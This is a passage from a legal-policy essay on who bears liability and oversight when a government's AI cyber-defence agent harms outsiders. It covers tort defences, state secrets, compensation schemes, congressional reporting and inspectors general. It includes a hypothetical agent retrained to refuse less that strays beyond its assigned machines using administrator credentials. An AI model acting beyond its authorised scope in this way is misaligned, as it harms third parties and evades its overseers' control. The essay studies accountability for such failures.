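The most blame belongs to whoever let the agent into service despite the laboratory's warning, whether that was the approving official or staff who hid the warning. This kind of failure was known, precautions were available, and there was no emergency. Even if staff hid the warning, the agency would be at fault for a procedure that let an official approve an agent without seeing its test results.

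The laboratory's disclosure counts in its favour, and on Sparrow's reasoning it shifts responsibility for the disclosed risk to the agency. But the number of stray runs alone would be a poor warning if the laboratory also knew what the agent had done on the other machines. The laboratory also had reason to look for a connection, because it had just changed the model at the agency's request. It would deserve little blame if it investigated, found no cause and said so, but a good deal more if it shipped the agent without looking because its customer was in a hurry.

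Even if the integrator knew nothing about the stray runs, it was careless to give administrator credentials to an agent when published guidance advised against it. If the agency insisted on those credentials, the integrator should at least have objected in writing.

There would be a real gap in blame only if all of them had done their jobs properly. Suppose the laboratory had investigated the stray runs, the integrator had narrowed the credentials, and the agency had tested the result thoroughly, but the agent had still found a way out that no competent person would have expected. Nobody would deserve blame, but the domestic company would still have lost $40 million and would want to know whom it could sue.

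## Claims in court against contractors and the government

The domestic company in the worked case has no contract with any of the parties, so to recover its $40 million it would have to bring a *tort* claim, which is a lawsuit for harm that does not require a breach of contract. In the United States such claims rest mostly on state law. The company would usually have to prove that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this caused its loss. It could sue the laboratory, the integrator or the government, but each might have defences that an ordinary software supplier or its customer would lack.

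A contractor can sometimes avoid liability by showing that it followed the government's instructions. The government can rely on *sovereign immunity*, the rule that nobody can sue a state without its consent.

### Contractors that followed orders

In *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor built dikes on the Missouri River under military orders, and the work washed away part of a neighbouring property. The Supreme Court held that the contractor owed the landowners nothing, because the government had validly authorised the project and the contractor had merely carried it out.

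The Court later extended this reasoning to the design of equipment. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed off Virginia Beach during a training exercise. The copilot, David Boyle, survived the impact but drowned. His father argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the pressure of the water, and a jury awarded him $725,000 from the manufacturer. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled, five to four, that state law cannot make a supplier liable for a design defect in military equipment if three conditions hold:

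1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government of any dangers that it knew about and the government did not.

The first two conditions are meant to ensure that a government officer considered the feature in question, so that the lawsuit in effect challenges a government decision. Without the third, a supplier would have an incentive to hide a danger, because reporting it might lose the contract and keeping quiet would carry no liability.

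Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that approval might be no more than a "rubber stamp" from an official who had not noticed the defect or could not have recognised it. His objection is even stronger for AI, because an official can see from a drawing which way a hatch opens, but nobody can tell from a trained model's parameters how it will behave.

The Court also rejected a stricter test, under which a contractor that helped design the equipment would have escaped liability only if it had warned of the risks, told the government about other designs it reasonably knew of, and received clear permission to go ahead anyway. The majority thought the test would discourage contractors from contributing to designs. For trained models, the stricter test seems better because the laboratory may be the only party that knows the alternatives.

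### Two rulings in 2026

GEO Group runs a detention centre in Aurora, Colorado, for US Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Detainees sued the company over its cleaning policy and work programme, which they said amounted to forced labour. GEO replied that the agency had authorised both. The trial judge rejected this defence, and GEO appealed before the case went to trial.

In February 2026 the Supreme Court held unanimously that GEO could not immediately appeal the denial of its *Yearsley* defence. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that *Yearsley* provides "a defense to liability, not an immunity from suit" (quoted in Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Holds That Denials Of Contractor “Immunity” Are Not Immediately Appealable*, 2026). Mann explains in *Court rejects ICE contractor’s right to immediate appeal* that an immunity spares a defendant the trial, whereas a defence spares it only from having to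 pay. A contractor can still ask the trial judge to certify the question for an early appeal.

This procedural point matters to anyone an AI agent has harmed, because a lawsuit that gets past its early stages reaches *discovery*, when each side can demand documents and question witnesses. The injured person may then be able to obtain the orders that a laboratory claims it was following.

The other ruling concerned a suicide bombing in 2016 at Bagram Airfield, a US base in Afghanistan. Fluor, a military contractor, was responsible for supervising Ahmad Nayeb, an Afghan employee of its subcontractor. Nayeb, a Taliban operative, built a bomb on the base with tools he did not need for his job, then walked around unescorted for nearly an hour. When Winston Hencely, an Army specialist, confronted him, Nayeb detonated the bomb, killing five people and leaving Hencely permanently disabled. The Army's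 investigation found Fluor primarily responsible.

Hencely sued Fluor for negligence under South Carolina law. The lower courts threw the case out, holding that federal law *pre-empts*, or displaces, state claims against contractors that work under military command in wartime. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed their decision by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026), though Hencely still has to prove his case. The majority held that federal law did not displace his claims where the government had "neither ordered nor authorized" the conduct. The military had required Fluor to hire Afghans, but it had not told Fluor to leave Nayeb unsupervised.

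The Army had blamed Fluor for the attack, but the government's lawyers argued in court that Hencely could not sue Fluor. He could not sue the government either, so if the court had accepted this argument, he would have had no one to sue for negligence.

### Did the government direct the behaviour?

No court appears to have applied these rulings to an AI system's emergent behaviour, so their effect on the worked case can only be inferred.

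The closest guide is an example in *Boyle* in which the government orders an air conditioner and specifies its cooling capacity, but not how to build it. State law may still require the manufacturer to include a safety feature, because the manufacturer can do so and still deliver the specified cooling. The agency in the worked case likewise specified a detection rate of 95% but said nothing about the agent's other conduct. Nothing in the contract prevented the laboratory from keeping the agent on its assigned machines, so the laboratory would probably have no *Boyle* defence if it carelessly failed to do so. Its warning about the two stray runs might satisfy the third condition, but the laboratory has to satisfy all three.

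*Boyle* also gives little protection to suppliers of stock products. If a procurement officer orders helicopters by model number and their hatches happen to open outwards, the government has no significant interest in that feature. The same should be true when an agency buys a commercial AI model without modification. An injured outsider may therefore have a better claim against the vendor after a vendor-driven purchase, even though such a purchase leaves the agency with few promises to enforce.

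By contrast, the agency's request for fewer refusals would help the laboratory. If the domestic company argues that the laboratory was careless to make the model less likely to refuse, the laboratory can answer that the agency ordered the change. It would then be in a similar position to the helicopter manufacturer, whose contract called for the hatch that Boyle's father complained about. The laboratory's answer is strengthened by the agency's acceptance of the agent after a warning, and would be stronger still if tests showed that the change had made the agent stray more often.

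A court could still reject this defense, because "fewer refusals" is hardly a precise specification. If the agency had approved the training examples, the laboratory could more plausibly say that a government officer had considered the feature. The company could also avoid the problem by accepting that the agency wanted fewer refusals and arguing that the laboratory should have added a limit on machines outside the assigned list. The agency had never forbidden such a limit.

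An "any lawful use" clause would probably not help the laboratory much, because choosing a model's uses is very different from ordering an agent to disrupt a stranger's computers.

The integrator's position depends on who chose the administrator credentials. If the agency ordered them in writing, the integrator could argue that it was following instructions. If the integrator chose them to make installation easier, and officials merely failed to object, the Bagram ruling would count against it.

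There is also some doubt about which defence applies to AI. *Boyle* concerned the purchase of equipment, and in 2008 the Pentagon told contractors that the *Boyle* defence did not protect service providers. Since agencies often buy AI as a service, a laboratory that runs a model for an agency might have to rely on *Yearsley* and show that the government authorised the act itself.

Changing contractors creates further uncertainty. Skubisz-Gonzalez's *Has the law of products liability kept up with current military contractor* discusses an Army mixed-reality headset that Microsoft began developing in 2018. A Pentagon audit found that the product description contained no measure of whether soldiers would accept the headset, although the Army was relying on their acceptance. In April 2025 the Army transferred the contract to Anduril, whose software had to run on Microsoft's hardware. If the combination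 failed and injured a soldier, it could be hard to say what the government had specified or which company to sue. An AI agent that combines one company's model with another's tools presents the same difficulty.

Freshfields' *Supreme Court Narrows “Battlefield Preemption” for Government Contractors* (2026) advises companies to negotiate protective specifications and keep records of the government's directions. A laboratory following this advice might ask an agency to approve a specification as broad as "any action necessary to trace an intrusion". If a court accepted that as direction, the laboratory could escape liability for almost anything the agent did. Courts should instead ask whether an official had considered the particular risk, since that was the Supreme Court's reason in *Boyle* for requiring precise specifications.

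### The case against letting juries decide

Justice Samuel Alito argued in his dissent in the Bagram case that the Constitution gives only the federal government the power to wage war, so state tort law should not apply in an active war zone. He also thought the trial would do practical harm. Fluor had said it would blame the military, which had cleared Nayeb to work on the base although it knew of his past with the Taliban, so a jury might have to judge that decision. Lawyers could demand sensitive documents and cross-examine commanders, and future contractors given an order might consider how a jury could judge it years later.

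The constitutional argument is weaker when an agent disrupts a company inside the United States, far from any fighting. The concern about evidence is stronger, because a trial over who gave the agent its credentials could reveal how the agency defends its network. That risk is a good reason for a judge to restrict particular documents or questions, but a poor one for rejecting every such claim before anyone knows which secrets the case involves.

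Alito also pointed out that the contractor might pay for the government's mistakes. Under South Carolina law, if the military and Fluor were both at fault, Fluor could owe all of Hencely's compensatory damages, because sovereign immunity protects the military. In the worked case, a similar rule could make the laboratory pay the whole $40 million even if the agency had made the worst decisions. That would be hard on the laboratory, but if nobody could sue it, the whole loss would stay with a company that had no say in the project. The laboratory could have raised its price or declined the work.

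Congress can change these rules. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor Operating in a Combat* (2026) lists options that range from barring such suits to writing the Court's ruling into statute. It cites atomic weapons testing as a field where Congress has already protected contractors, by requiring claimants to sue the United States instead. That arrangement helps claimants only if they have a realistic chance of winning against the government.

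### Suing the United States

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 is the main law under which the federal government consents to be sued for torts. It allows claims over the carelessness of federal employees where local law would hold a private person liable. The claimant must first file a claim with the agency concerned. If the claim goes to court, a judge decides it without a jury and cannot award punitive damages.

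Because an AI agent is not a federal employee, the domestic company would need to identify a person at the agency who had been careless, such as the official who approved the agent or the analyst who was supposed to watch it. The Act also excludes independent contractors, so the government is not normally liable for carelessness by the laboratory or the integrator. A laboratory's engineers could be treated as government employees if they worked inside an agency under officials' daily supervision, because courts consider how closely the government controlled the details of the work.

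The greatest obstacle is the exception for *discretionary functions*. The government keeps its immunity if the employee had a choice and that choice involved policy, such as weighing safety against cost or military need, even if the employee chose badly. The exception would probably cover an official who read the laboratory's warning but decided that the agency needed the agent anyway.

An employee has no discretion, however, to break a binding rule. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby had contracted polio from a vaccine. The Supreme Court let the family's claim proceed because they alleged that officials had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the regulations required. If a binding rule required the agency to test its agent in realistic conditions and staff skipped the test, the domestic company could make the same argument.

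Vague rules unfortunately give the government an advantage, because an agency cannot violate binding rules on AI agents if it has none. Waivers may have the same effect. If an official with the necessary authority waives a required test, a court might treat skipping the test as a policy choice, even though the waiver made the failure more likely.

*Martin v. United States* (2025) removed one obstacle to suing the government but left the exception for discretionary functions in place. In 2017 an FBI team looking for a suspect in Atlanta raided the wrong house, where a couple and a seven-year-old boy lived. An appeals court rejected the family's claims, partly because it thought state tort law gave way when federal officers were carrying out federal policy. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed, since the Tort Claims Act is itself a federal law and bases the government's liability on state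 law. It also held that a special provision on law-enforcement officers did not override the exception, and it sent the case back for a decision on whether the exception applied.

An AI agent that disrupts the wrong company's computers resembles the team that raided the wrong house in *Martin*. After that decision, the government could not defeat the company's claim merely by saying that the agent was serving national security. It could still argue that approving the agent was a policy choice. The company would have a better chance if it could base its claim on an ordinary mistake that involved no policy choice, such as someone typing the wrong address into the list of machines.

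The company in the allied country faces a simpler bar because the Act excludes claims that arise abroad. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Supreme Court held that this exclusion covers any injury suffered in a foreign country, even if the careless decision was made in the United States. It would therefore apply even though the agency approved the agent at its American headquarters.

The service member cannot sue the government either, because of a rule the Court created in *Feres v. United States* (1950). In one of the cases decided under that name, a soldier had died in a barracks fire that his family blamed on an unsafe heating system. The Court ruled that the Act does not cover injuries "incident to service", partly because Congress already provides benefits for injured troops and their families. The rule does not protect contractors. In *Boyle*, the Court declined to base their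 defence on it, reasoning that it would block suits even over features the government had never asked for.

### Iran Air Flight 655

The Act's exception for combatant activities in wartime can defeat claims over mistakes involving highly automated systems. On 3 July 1988 the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser with the computerised Aegis air-defence system, was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf. Its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for an F-14 fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Relatives sued the United States for operating the ship carelessly, and several companies for design defects in Aegis.

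The Ninth Circuit's *Koohi v. United States* (1992) rejected both sets of claims. Congress had never declared war on Iran, but the court held that "time of war" included a significant armed conflict that the president had deliberately entered. It also held that the exception applied whether the Navy's missiles turned out to be "smart" or dumb. The court reasoned that fear of lawsuits should not make troops overcautious in combat, and that it would make little sense to compensate a few victims of carelessness when war deliberately harms so many others. It also reasoned that few Americans would want to punish troops for what they did to protect their own lives.

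The court found that federal law also displaced the claims against the manufacturers, even though sovereign immunity did not protect them. It reasoned that neither the Navy nor its suppliers owed a duty of care to people against whom the military had directed force. The Navy's own inquiry had concluded that Aegis worked as designed and that the crew had misread the information it provided. The families could not test that conclusion at trial because the court dismissed the suit.

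It is unclear how much of this protection for manufacturers survives the Bagram ruling. The majority said that any similar federal interest could displace state law only where the conduct was fairly the military's own. The Navy decided to fire on the airliner, but a hidden software fault would arguably count as the manufacturer's conduct. The three reasons in *Koohi* also apply poorly to the worked case. Nobody chose to use force against the domestic company, and officials who approve software in an office are not making decisions in combat. The government's exception might still apply if the agent had been defending a network that US forces were using in active hostilities.

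### When the evidence is secret

Even a claim that avoids all these exceptions can fail because the evidence is secret. Under the *state secrets privilege*, the government can withhold information from a lawsuit if disclosure would harm national security. The head of the department must personally consider the matter. The government can also intervene in a case between private parties, so an agency could use the privilege in a suit against its own laboratory.

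The state secrets privilege can defeat a claim even when the plaintiffs have extensive evidence. In 1987, an Iraqi jet hit the US warship USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 of the crew. Sailors' families sued General Dynamics and other companies over alleged defects in Phalanx, a weapon system that was supposed to defend the ship. They produced 2,500 pages of evidence, including congressional reports and statements from former employees and the ship's former captain. The Fifth Circuit nevertheless upheld the dismissal of the case in *Bareford v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1992). To prove a defect, the families had to show what Phalanx should have done in that attack and why it failed, which required secret technical data. The court added that witnesses might reveal secrets under cross-examination even if the families relied only on public material. Another appeals court had reached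 the same result in *Zuckerbraun v. General Dynamics Corporation* (1991).

The domestic company in the worked case might have a slightly easier task, because it could use its own logs to show that the agent had entered its systems and what damage followed. But it would still need to show that somebody had been careless, and the laboratory's warning, the test results and the approval file might all be classified. The laboratory might also argue that it could not defend itself without secret evidence, which many courts accept as a separate reason to dismiss a claim.

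An agency that made the careless decision has an interest in claiming the state secrets privilege. *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), which established the modern rule, shows the risk. The widows of three civilians killed in a military plane crash asked for the Air Force's accident report, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold the report without reading it. Made public decades later, it described maintenance failures and contained little about the secret equipment on board. A later court found that the original claim had not been fraudulent, but judges should still read the disputed material before they end a case. They should also consider whether a narrower question, such as whether the agent entered the company's machines, could be tried without revealing secrets.

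Secrecy can also prevent a court from deciding a dispute between the agency and its supplier. In 2011, the Supreme Court ruled in a case between the government and contractors, including General Dynamics, over a cancelled stealth aircraft. According to JURIST's *Supreme Court rules on breach of contract suit involving state secrets* (2011), the Court said both sides must have accepted the risk that secrecy would prevent a ruling on claims of inadequate performance. The agency in the worked case could therefore have a valid warranty claim against the laboratory but be unable to enforce it.

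### The injured outsiders in the worked case

The table shows the likely position of the three injured outsiders under US law, leaving aside secrecy, which could defeat any of the claims.

| Injured party | Against the laboratory | Against the integrator | Against the US government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic company | Possible, but may fail because the loss is purely financial or because the agency directed the change | Possible, unless the agency ordered the wide credentials | Probably fails as a discretionary function, unless staff broke a binding rule |
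| Service member | Possible, but may fail for lack of proof that the agent's training caused the injury | Possible, unless the agency ordered the wide credentials | Fails under *Feres* |
| Company in an allied country | Possible, with the same weaknesses as the domestic company's claim, and perhaps under foreign law | Possible, unless the agency ordered the wide credentials | Fails because the injury happened abroad |

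Many US states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, because one careless act can cost many businesses money. The two companies would therefore try to show that the agent had damaged their property. Courts disagree about whether lost or corrupted data counts as property damage. The restriction does not apply to the service member's claim, which is for physical injury.

The claims against the integrator look strongest if it chose the credentials itself, since that went against published guidance. The service member would also have to prove that the agent, rather than some unrelated fault, made the system on the base fail. In *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993), heard in the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, families claimed that a manufacturing defect had made a missile veer off course and hit US Marines. The manufacturer argued that the case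 involved political questions and state secrets, and that federal law displaced the claims. The court dismissed the case. After the Bagram ruling, the argument that federal law displaces such claims would be harder to win, since the government does not order a manufacturing defect, but the secrecy argument would be as strong as before.

The allied company might prefer to sue in its own country. A claim there against the US government would raise the issue of foreign state immunity, which is a matter of international law.

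### How British law differs

Under the Crown Proceedings Act 1947, people in Britain can generally sue the government for its employees' carelessness. Service members have been able to do so since 1987, when Parliament suspended a bar similar to *Feres*, although ministers can revive it in an emergency. British courts recognise a *combat immunity*, but the UK Supreme Court read it narrowly in *Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013). Some of the claims arose after a British tank in Iraq mistakenly fired on another. The Court let the families argue that the ministry should have provided better identification equipment and training beforehand, because the immunity did not cover decisions made far from the pressures of battle. The service member in the worked case would therefore have a better chance against the British government than against the American one.

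Britain has another way of handling secret evidence. Under the Justice and Security Act 2013, a judge can consider it in a closed hearing. The claimant cannot attend, but a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate represents the claimant's interests. This is imperfect because the special advocate usually cannot discuss the secret evidence with the claimant. It is still better for an injured person than dismissal, because someone outside the agency can challenge its account. The two companies would gain less from British law, which also generally denies compensation for purely financial loss caused by carelessness.

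### Compensation without proof of fault

A no-fault scheme would pay people harmed by a government's AI agent without requiring them to prove that anyone had been careless. This would suit harm from emergent behaviour, which is difficult to trace to a cause and may be nobody's fault. It would also reduce the problem of secrecy, because an official with a security clearance could compare the claimant's logs with the agency's and confirm that the agent had caused the damage without revealing how it worked.

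The United States has a precedent from its nuclear tests in Nevada. People who had lived downwind and later developed cancer sued the government, and in 1984 a trial judge ruled in favour of some of them. An appeals court overturned the judgment in 1987 because it considered the conduct of the tests a discretionary function. Congress then passed the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990, which initially offered $50,000 to people who had lived in certain areas at certain times and contracted a listed disease, without requiring them to prove that radiation had caused it. The scheme shows that a legislature can pay victims whom the courts have turned away, but the payments came decades after the tests and were modest for someone with cancer.

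A compensation scheme for harm caused by AI would be harder to design. Claims are quick to check against a list of diseases and places, but each claim involving an AI agent would concern a different kind of damage. Business losses could also be very large. A sensible scheme might cover physical injury in full and financial loss up to a limit, so the domestic company might recover only part of its $40 million.

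The stronger objection to a no-fault scheme is that it removes a reason to be careful. But lawsuits deter federal agencies less than they appear to, because a central fund, not the agency's own budget, pays most judgments against the government. A no-fault scheme that charged the agency directly could give it more reason to limit its agents. Contractors should remain liable for their own carelessness, and the scheme should be able to recover its payments from them.

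Payments could also become a way of buying silence. The United States paid the estates of Flight 655's passengers but made a point of not admitting wrongdoing, as one of the judges in the Ninth Circuit case noted. Families of the Stark's dead received a share of more than $27 million from Iraq, but no court examined their claims about Phalanx. Neither payment came with a finding on whether a weapon system had failed. A no-fault scheme should therefore leave any investigation in place and should not require claimants to promise confidentiality.

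A no-fault compensation scheme would also need a duty to tell people that an AI agent had harmed them. Otherwise, the company in the worked case might see only an unexplained computer failure and never learn that it had a claim. Once told, the company would benefit most from the scheme if the laboratory, the integrator and the agency had all taken proper care, because a negligence claim would then fail against all three and the scheme might be its only source of compensation.

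## Oversight of secret programmes by legislatures and watchdogs

A duty to tell injured people is hard to apply when the AI agent's existence is secret. Democracies partly deal with this by letting a few elected representatives and official watchdogs see secret information. These overseers cannot award the domestic company its $40 million, but if they find out that something went wrong, they can question officials, cut the programme's money and change the law.

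### What US agencies must tell Congress

Each chamber of Congress has an intelligence committee that handles classified material. Under 50 U.S.C. 3091, the president must keep both committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities and promptly report any illegal ones. Section 3092 gives agency heads a similar duty. This duty covers activities that others carry out on an agency's behalf, so an agency cannot avoid it by hiring a contractor. It also covers any "significant intelligence failure", which the agency must explain in writing.

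The statute does not define a significant failure. The director of national intelligence sets standards for reporting such failures, and agency heads apply them to their own agencies. They must also have "due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods, which gives a reluctant agency grounds for disclosing less.

Section 3093 covers *covert action*, which is an operation to influence conditions abroad while hiding the government's role. The president must approve it in writing and normally tell the congressional intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances, the president can at first tell only eight people: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of the two committees.

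Traditional military activities do not count as covert action. The Pentagon reports its cyber operations to the defence committees instead. It briefs them quarterly under 10 U.S.C. 484 and, for certain sensitive operations, notifies them in writing within 48 hours under section 395.

| Duty to report | Would the worked case trigger it? | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Significant intelligence failure | Probably, for the exposed records, if network defence counts as an intelligence activity | The head of the agency |
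| Illegal intelligence activity | Doubtful, since nobody meant the agent to enter other people's systems | The president, on the advice of government lawyers |
| Covert action | No, because the agency was not trying to influence anyone abroad | The president |
| Quarterly cyber briefing | Perhaps, if a military body ran the agent and the operation was significant | The Pentagon |
| 48-hour notice | Probably not, because it covers operations meant to affect a foreign country or terrorist group | The defense secretary |

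Most of these duties depend on what the government intended, so they are poorly suited to emergent behaviour. The duty to report failures does not depend on intent, but it lets the agency choose what to emphasise. An agency head could report the exposed records as a significant failure and leave out the two companies, whose losses did not harm intelligence work. Congress could close this gap by requiring a report whenever an agency's AI agent acts outside its authorised scope and harms an outsider.

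Committees also need to know what an agency ordered. Democratic senator Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July 2026 that the Pentagon had given "virtually no details" of its agreements with eight AI companies. MeriTalk's *Warren Seeks AI Contract Details From Pentagon, Tech Firms* reports that she said the Pentagon had withheld the details despite earlier requests from Congress. Legislators who have not seen a contract will find it hard to question the agency about whether it wanted a model that refuses fewer requests.

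### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia and former White House lawyer, calls this problem the "double black box" in her 2025 book of the same name. Engineers cannot fully explain how an AI system reaches its results, and outsiders cannot see into the security agency that uses it. Deeks is concerned that both together will make it harder to check whether agencies act lawfully and competently, have good reasons for what they do, and answer for their mistakes.

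Secrecy and AI each weaken the checks normally used on the other. In an ordinary secret programme, a committee can summon the official who made a decision and ask why, but if an AI agent made the decision, the official in charge may not know. Outside researchers can test a civilian company's model when it misbehaves and publish what they find, but they cannot test a version that exists only on a classified network.

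Deeks mainly proposes that Congress pass a law, modelled on the covert-action statute, on high-risk uses of AI in national security. The law would require senior officials, including the president for the gravest uses, to approve such uses and notify Congress. She also wants agencies to strengthen their internal checks, and she looks for help from outsiders who already know some of the secrets, such as technology companies and allied governments.

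The proposed law would make clear who had approved a system, which is often the hardest fact to establish after a failure. Its reach would depend on how it defined high risk. Legislators would surely include weapons that choose their own targets, but they might leave out an AI agent that defends an agency's own network, and the agency would probably be the first to decide whether that system was high risk. The committees would also need staff who could read a test report and understand why two stray runs in 500 mattered.

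Allies and companies are less certain to be much of a check. An ally that depends on American intelligence has reason to keep its complaints private. A laboratory has reason to protect a customer, and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic showed other laboratories that they can suffer for resisting. Companies and allies may still pass on a warning, but they have no duty to represent the people an agent might harm.

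### Access to secrets, but not to operations

Other democracies have committees with access to secrets, but some of the laws that grant this access exclude particular operations. Malik, Nayak and colleagues compared six of these committees in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) and asked which could lawfully hear about an autonomous cyber operation within days of its approval.

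| Country and body | Main obstacle, according to the comparison |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee | The committee and the prime minister must both be satisfied that an operation is not ongoing |
| United States: House and Senate intelligence committees | The covert-action law does not cover operations under military authority |
| India: Standing Committee on Defence | No legal right to classified briefings on operations |
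| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | No authority over the armed forces' cyber units |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | No access to ongoing operations or the government's instructions about them |
| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | No power to review particular operations, whether past, current or planned |

Malik and colleagues conclude that at most one of the six, the pair of American committees, could receive such a notice under existing law. They think this arrangement was a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets because legislators promised not to second-guess operations in progress.

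The general finding is persuasive, but the count is less reliable. Malik and colleagues scored the six bodies themselves. As a check, they had three copies of a language model score the same laws separately. Those scores also showed that only one of the six could receive a notice, but they matched the researchers' own scores exactly in only 53% of cases. The researchers acknowledge that this check is no substitute for a second human reader.

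They also seem to have missed some relevant law. They describe US military cyber operations as subject only to quarterly reporting, but section 395 also requires 48-hour notices. British law lets the Intelligence and Security Committee consider information that an agency volunteers about an operation, even if the operation is continuing. The comparison covers only parliamentary bodies, so it leaves out Australia's Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, an independent official who can examine particular operations. The British and Australian examples weaken the claim that nobody outside the agencies may examine their operations, although a British agency still decides whether to volunteer information.

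The paper also claims, citing David Sanger's book on the operation, that no congressional committee heard about Stuxnet before its release. It is safer to conclude that no public record shows what congressional leaders knew about Stuxnet. In "Preparing the Battlefield", a 2008 New Yorker article, Seymour Hersh reported that these leaders had been told of a secret presidential order aimed partly at undermining Iran's nuclear programme, and that Congress had agreed to fund the covert campaign. Hersh did not mention a computer worm, so the leaders may have known about the campaign but not about Stuxnet.

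### A notice within 72 hours

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify its oversight committee within 72 hours of approving an autonomous system for offensive cyber operations that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the targets and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had weighed the expected harm against the military purpose. A minister could delay the committee's full review only until the operation ended, and would have to give reasons. Canada already has a similar rule on delaying reviews by its own committee of parliamentarians, though without the duty to notify.

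Officials can easily fill a written notice with empty assurances, so the committee could question the technical staff who reviewed the system in a closed session. The researchers expect officials to find it harder to keep up a false account under questioning than to write one, but admit that nobody appears to have tested this idea in a secret setting. They also acknowledge that legislators tend to neglect laborious inspections and wait for complaints. With a dated notice, legislators would at least know when to start asking questions.

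The plan would do nothing for the victims in the worked case, because it exempts purely defensive systems. The researchers do not want to discourage governments from defending themselves with AI. But an agent's purpose is not a reliable measure of the damage it can do, since an agent that hunts intruders may need the same skills and credentials as one that attacks. A better test would be whether the agent could change or disrupt systems that its owner does not control.

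The notice would also come too early to describe behaviour nobody foresaw. It could still be useful if the agency had to include unexplained test results. The committee would then know about the two stray runs before the agent did any harm, and the agency could not later claim that the runs had seemed unimportant.

### What secrecy protects

Agencies have good reasons to keep some information about AI failures from legislators. A report describing the conditions under which an AI agent strays from its assigned machines would show an intruder how to make it stray. Allies share intelligence on the understanding that it will not be passed on, and each additional reader increases the risk of a leak. Legislators may also use a secret briefing against a political opponent or interfere in an operation they only partly understand.

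These reasons justify limiting the details and the number of people who hear them. A committee can learn that an agent entered a company's systems, who approved it and what harm followed, without learning how to repeat the failure. The argument for delay is strongest during an operation and weakens once the agency has shut the agent down and fixed the flaw, so a time limit on secrecy makes more sense than a permanent bar.

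Secrecy can also hurt the agency that relies on it. When fewer people examine a system, they are less likely to notice a flaw, and an adversary may find it first.

### An NSA standard in Juniper's firewalls

The NSA wrote Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption needs. The National Institute of Standards and Technology made it part of an official standard in 2006.

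The method uses two fixed points, P and Q, on a mathematical curve. At each step, the generator multiplies Q by a secret number *s* to produce its output, and multiplies P by *s* to produce the next secret number. Anyone who knows a number *d* for which P = *d*Q can turn the output, *s*Q, into the next secret, because *d*(*s*Q) = *s*P. The generator drops a few digits from each output, but an attacker can recover them by trying about 65,000 possibilities. The attacker can then predict every later random number and decrypt the messages that depend on them.

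Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007 but did not claim that the NSA knew *d*. In 2013, news reports based on documents from former NSA contractor Edward Snowden indicated that the agency had deliberately put a weakness in the standard. The standards body then told people to stop using it. The NSA has never publicly confirmed a back door, though its research director later called the agency's continued support for the method regrettable.

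Juniper Networks, a US company, built Dual_EC into firewalls that US government agencies used. It chose its own value for Q and meant to pass the output through a second generator, which would have hidden the raw output from attackers. According to a 2016 analysis by Stephen Checkoway and colleagues, a programming error skipped that step. In 2012, intruders got into Juniper's source code and replaced its Q with their own, which could let them read traffic the firewalls were supposed to protect. Juniper disclosed the unauthorised code in December 2015.

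This case shows how a feature that suits a security agency can end up in a commercial product, pass to an adversary and harm the agency's own government, although the weakness was apparently deliberate rather than emergent behaviour. A model trained to refuse less poses a similar danger if someone steals it or it ends up in another product.

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, tried to find out who was responsible. In 2020, he and more than a dozen other members of Congress questioned Juniper. The company replied that it had added Dual_EC at a customer's request, but it did not name the customer. In October 2020, Joseph Menn reported for Reuters that the NSA had told Wyden's staff in 2018 about a "lessons learned" report on the affair, but said it could not find the report when they later asked for it.

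The report may really have been lost, but a member of the committee that oversees the NSA still could not obtain the agency's own account of a failure that had endangered government networks. Oversight depends on such records, so agencies that commission AI systems should have to preserve their requests to the laboratory and their reviews of any failure for as long as anyone might need to investigate.

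### Inspectors general

An inspector general is a government official who audits an agency, investigates misconduct and reports to both Congress and the agency's head. An inspector general might be best placed to investigate the worked case, because they can examine classified files without first deciding whether the public should see them.

By law, the inspector general who oversees all 18 US intelligence organisations has direct access to the information needed for the job, whatever its classification, but that access is much weaker in practice. The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community's *Semiannual Report* (2026) describes "substantive delays" in getting information. Staff have no technical access to most records outside the office of the director of national intelligence, so they often have to request them from components that may be led by the people under investigation,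 which creates opportunities to hide evidence. The office issued no subpoenas of its own in the six months to March 2026.

In *Statement for the Record*, Fox (2026) told the House Intelligence Committee in June that agencies "delay, deter, deny". In one case, a contractor had searched 159 people's security files without permission, and investigators waited 16 months for coordination with the FBI before they could interview the contractor. In another, Fox's staff asked a different watchdog office whether it was reviewing a certain matter. The office replied that it knew of no relevant documents, although it had begun its own review eight days earlier.

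Fox, the inspector general, was asking Congress for criminal investigators and stronger powers, so he had reason to stress the obstacles. But his request to inspect all systems, with no exception for new technology, is especially relevant to AI agents. If an agency took 16 months to hand over an agent's logs, it might have replaced the model and rebuilt the network by then, leaving investigators unable to replay the failure.

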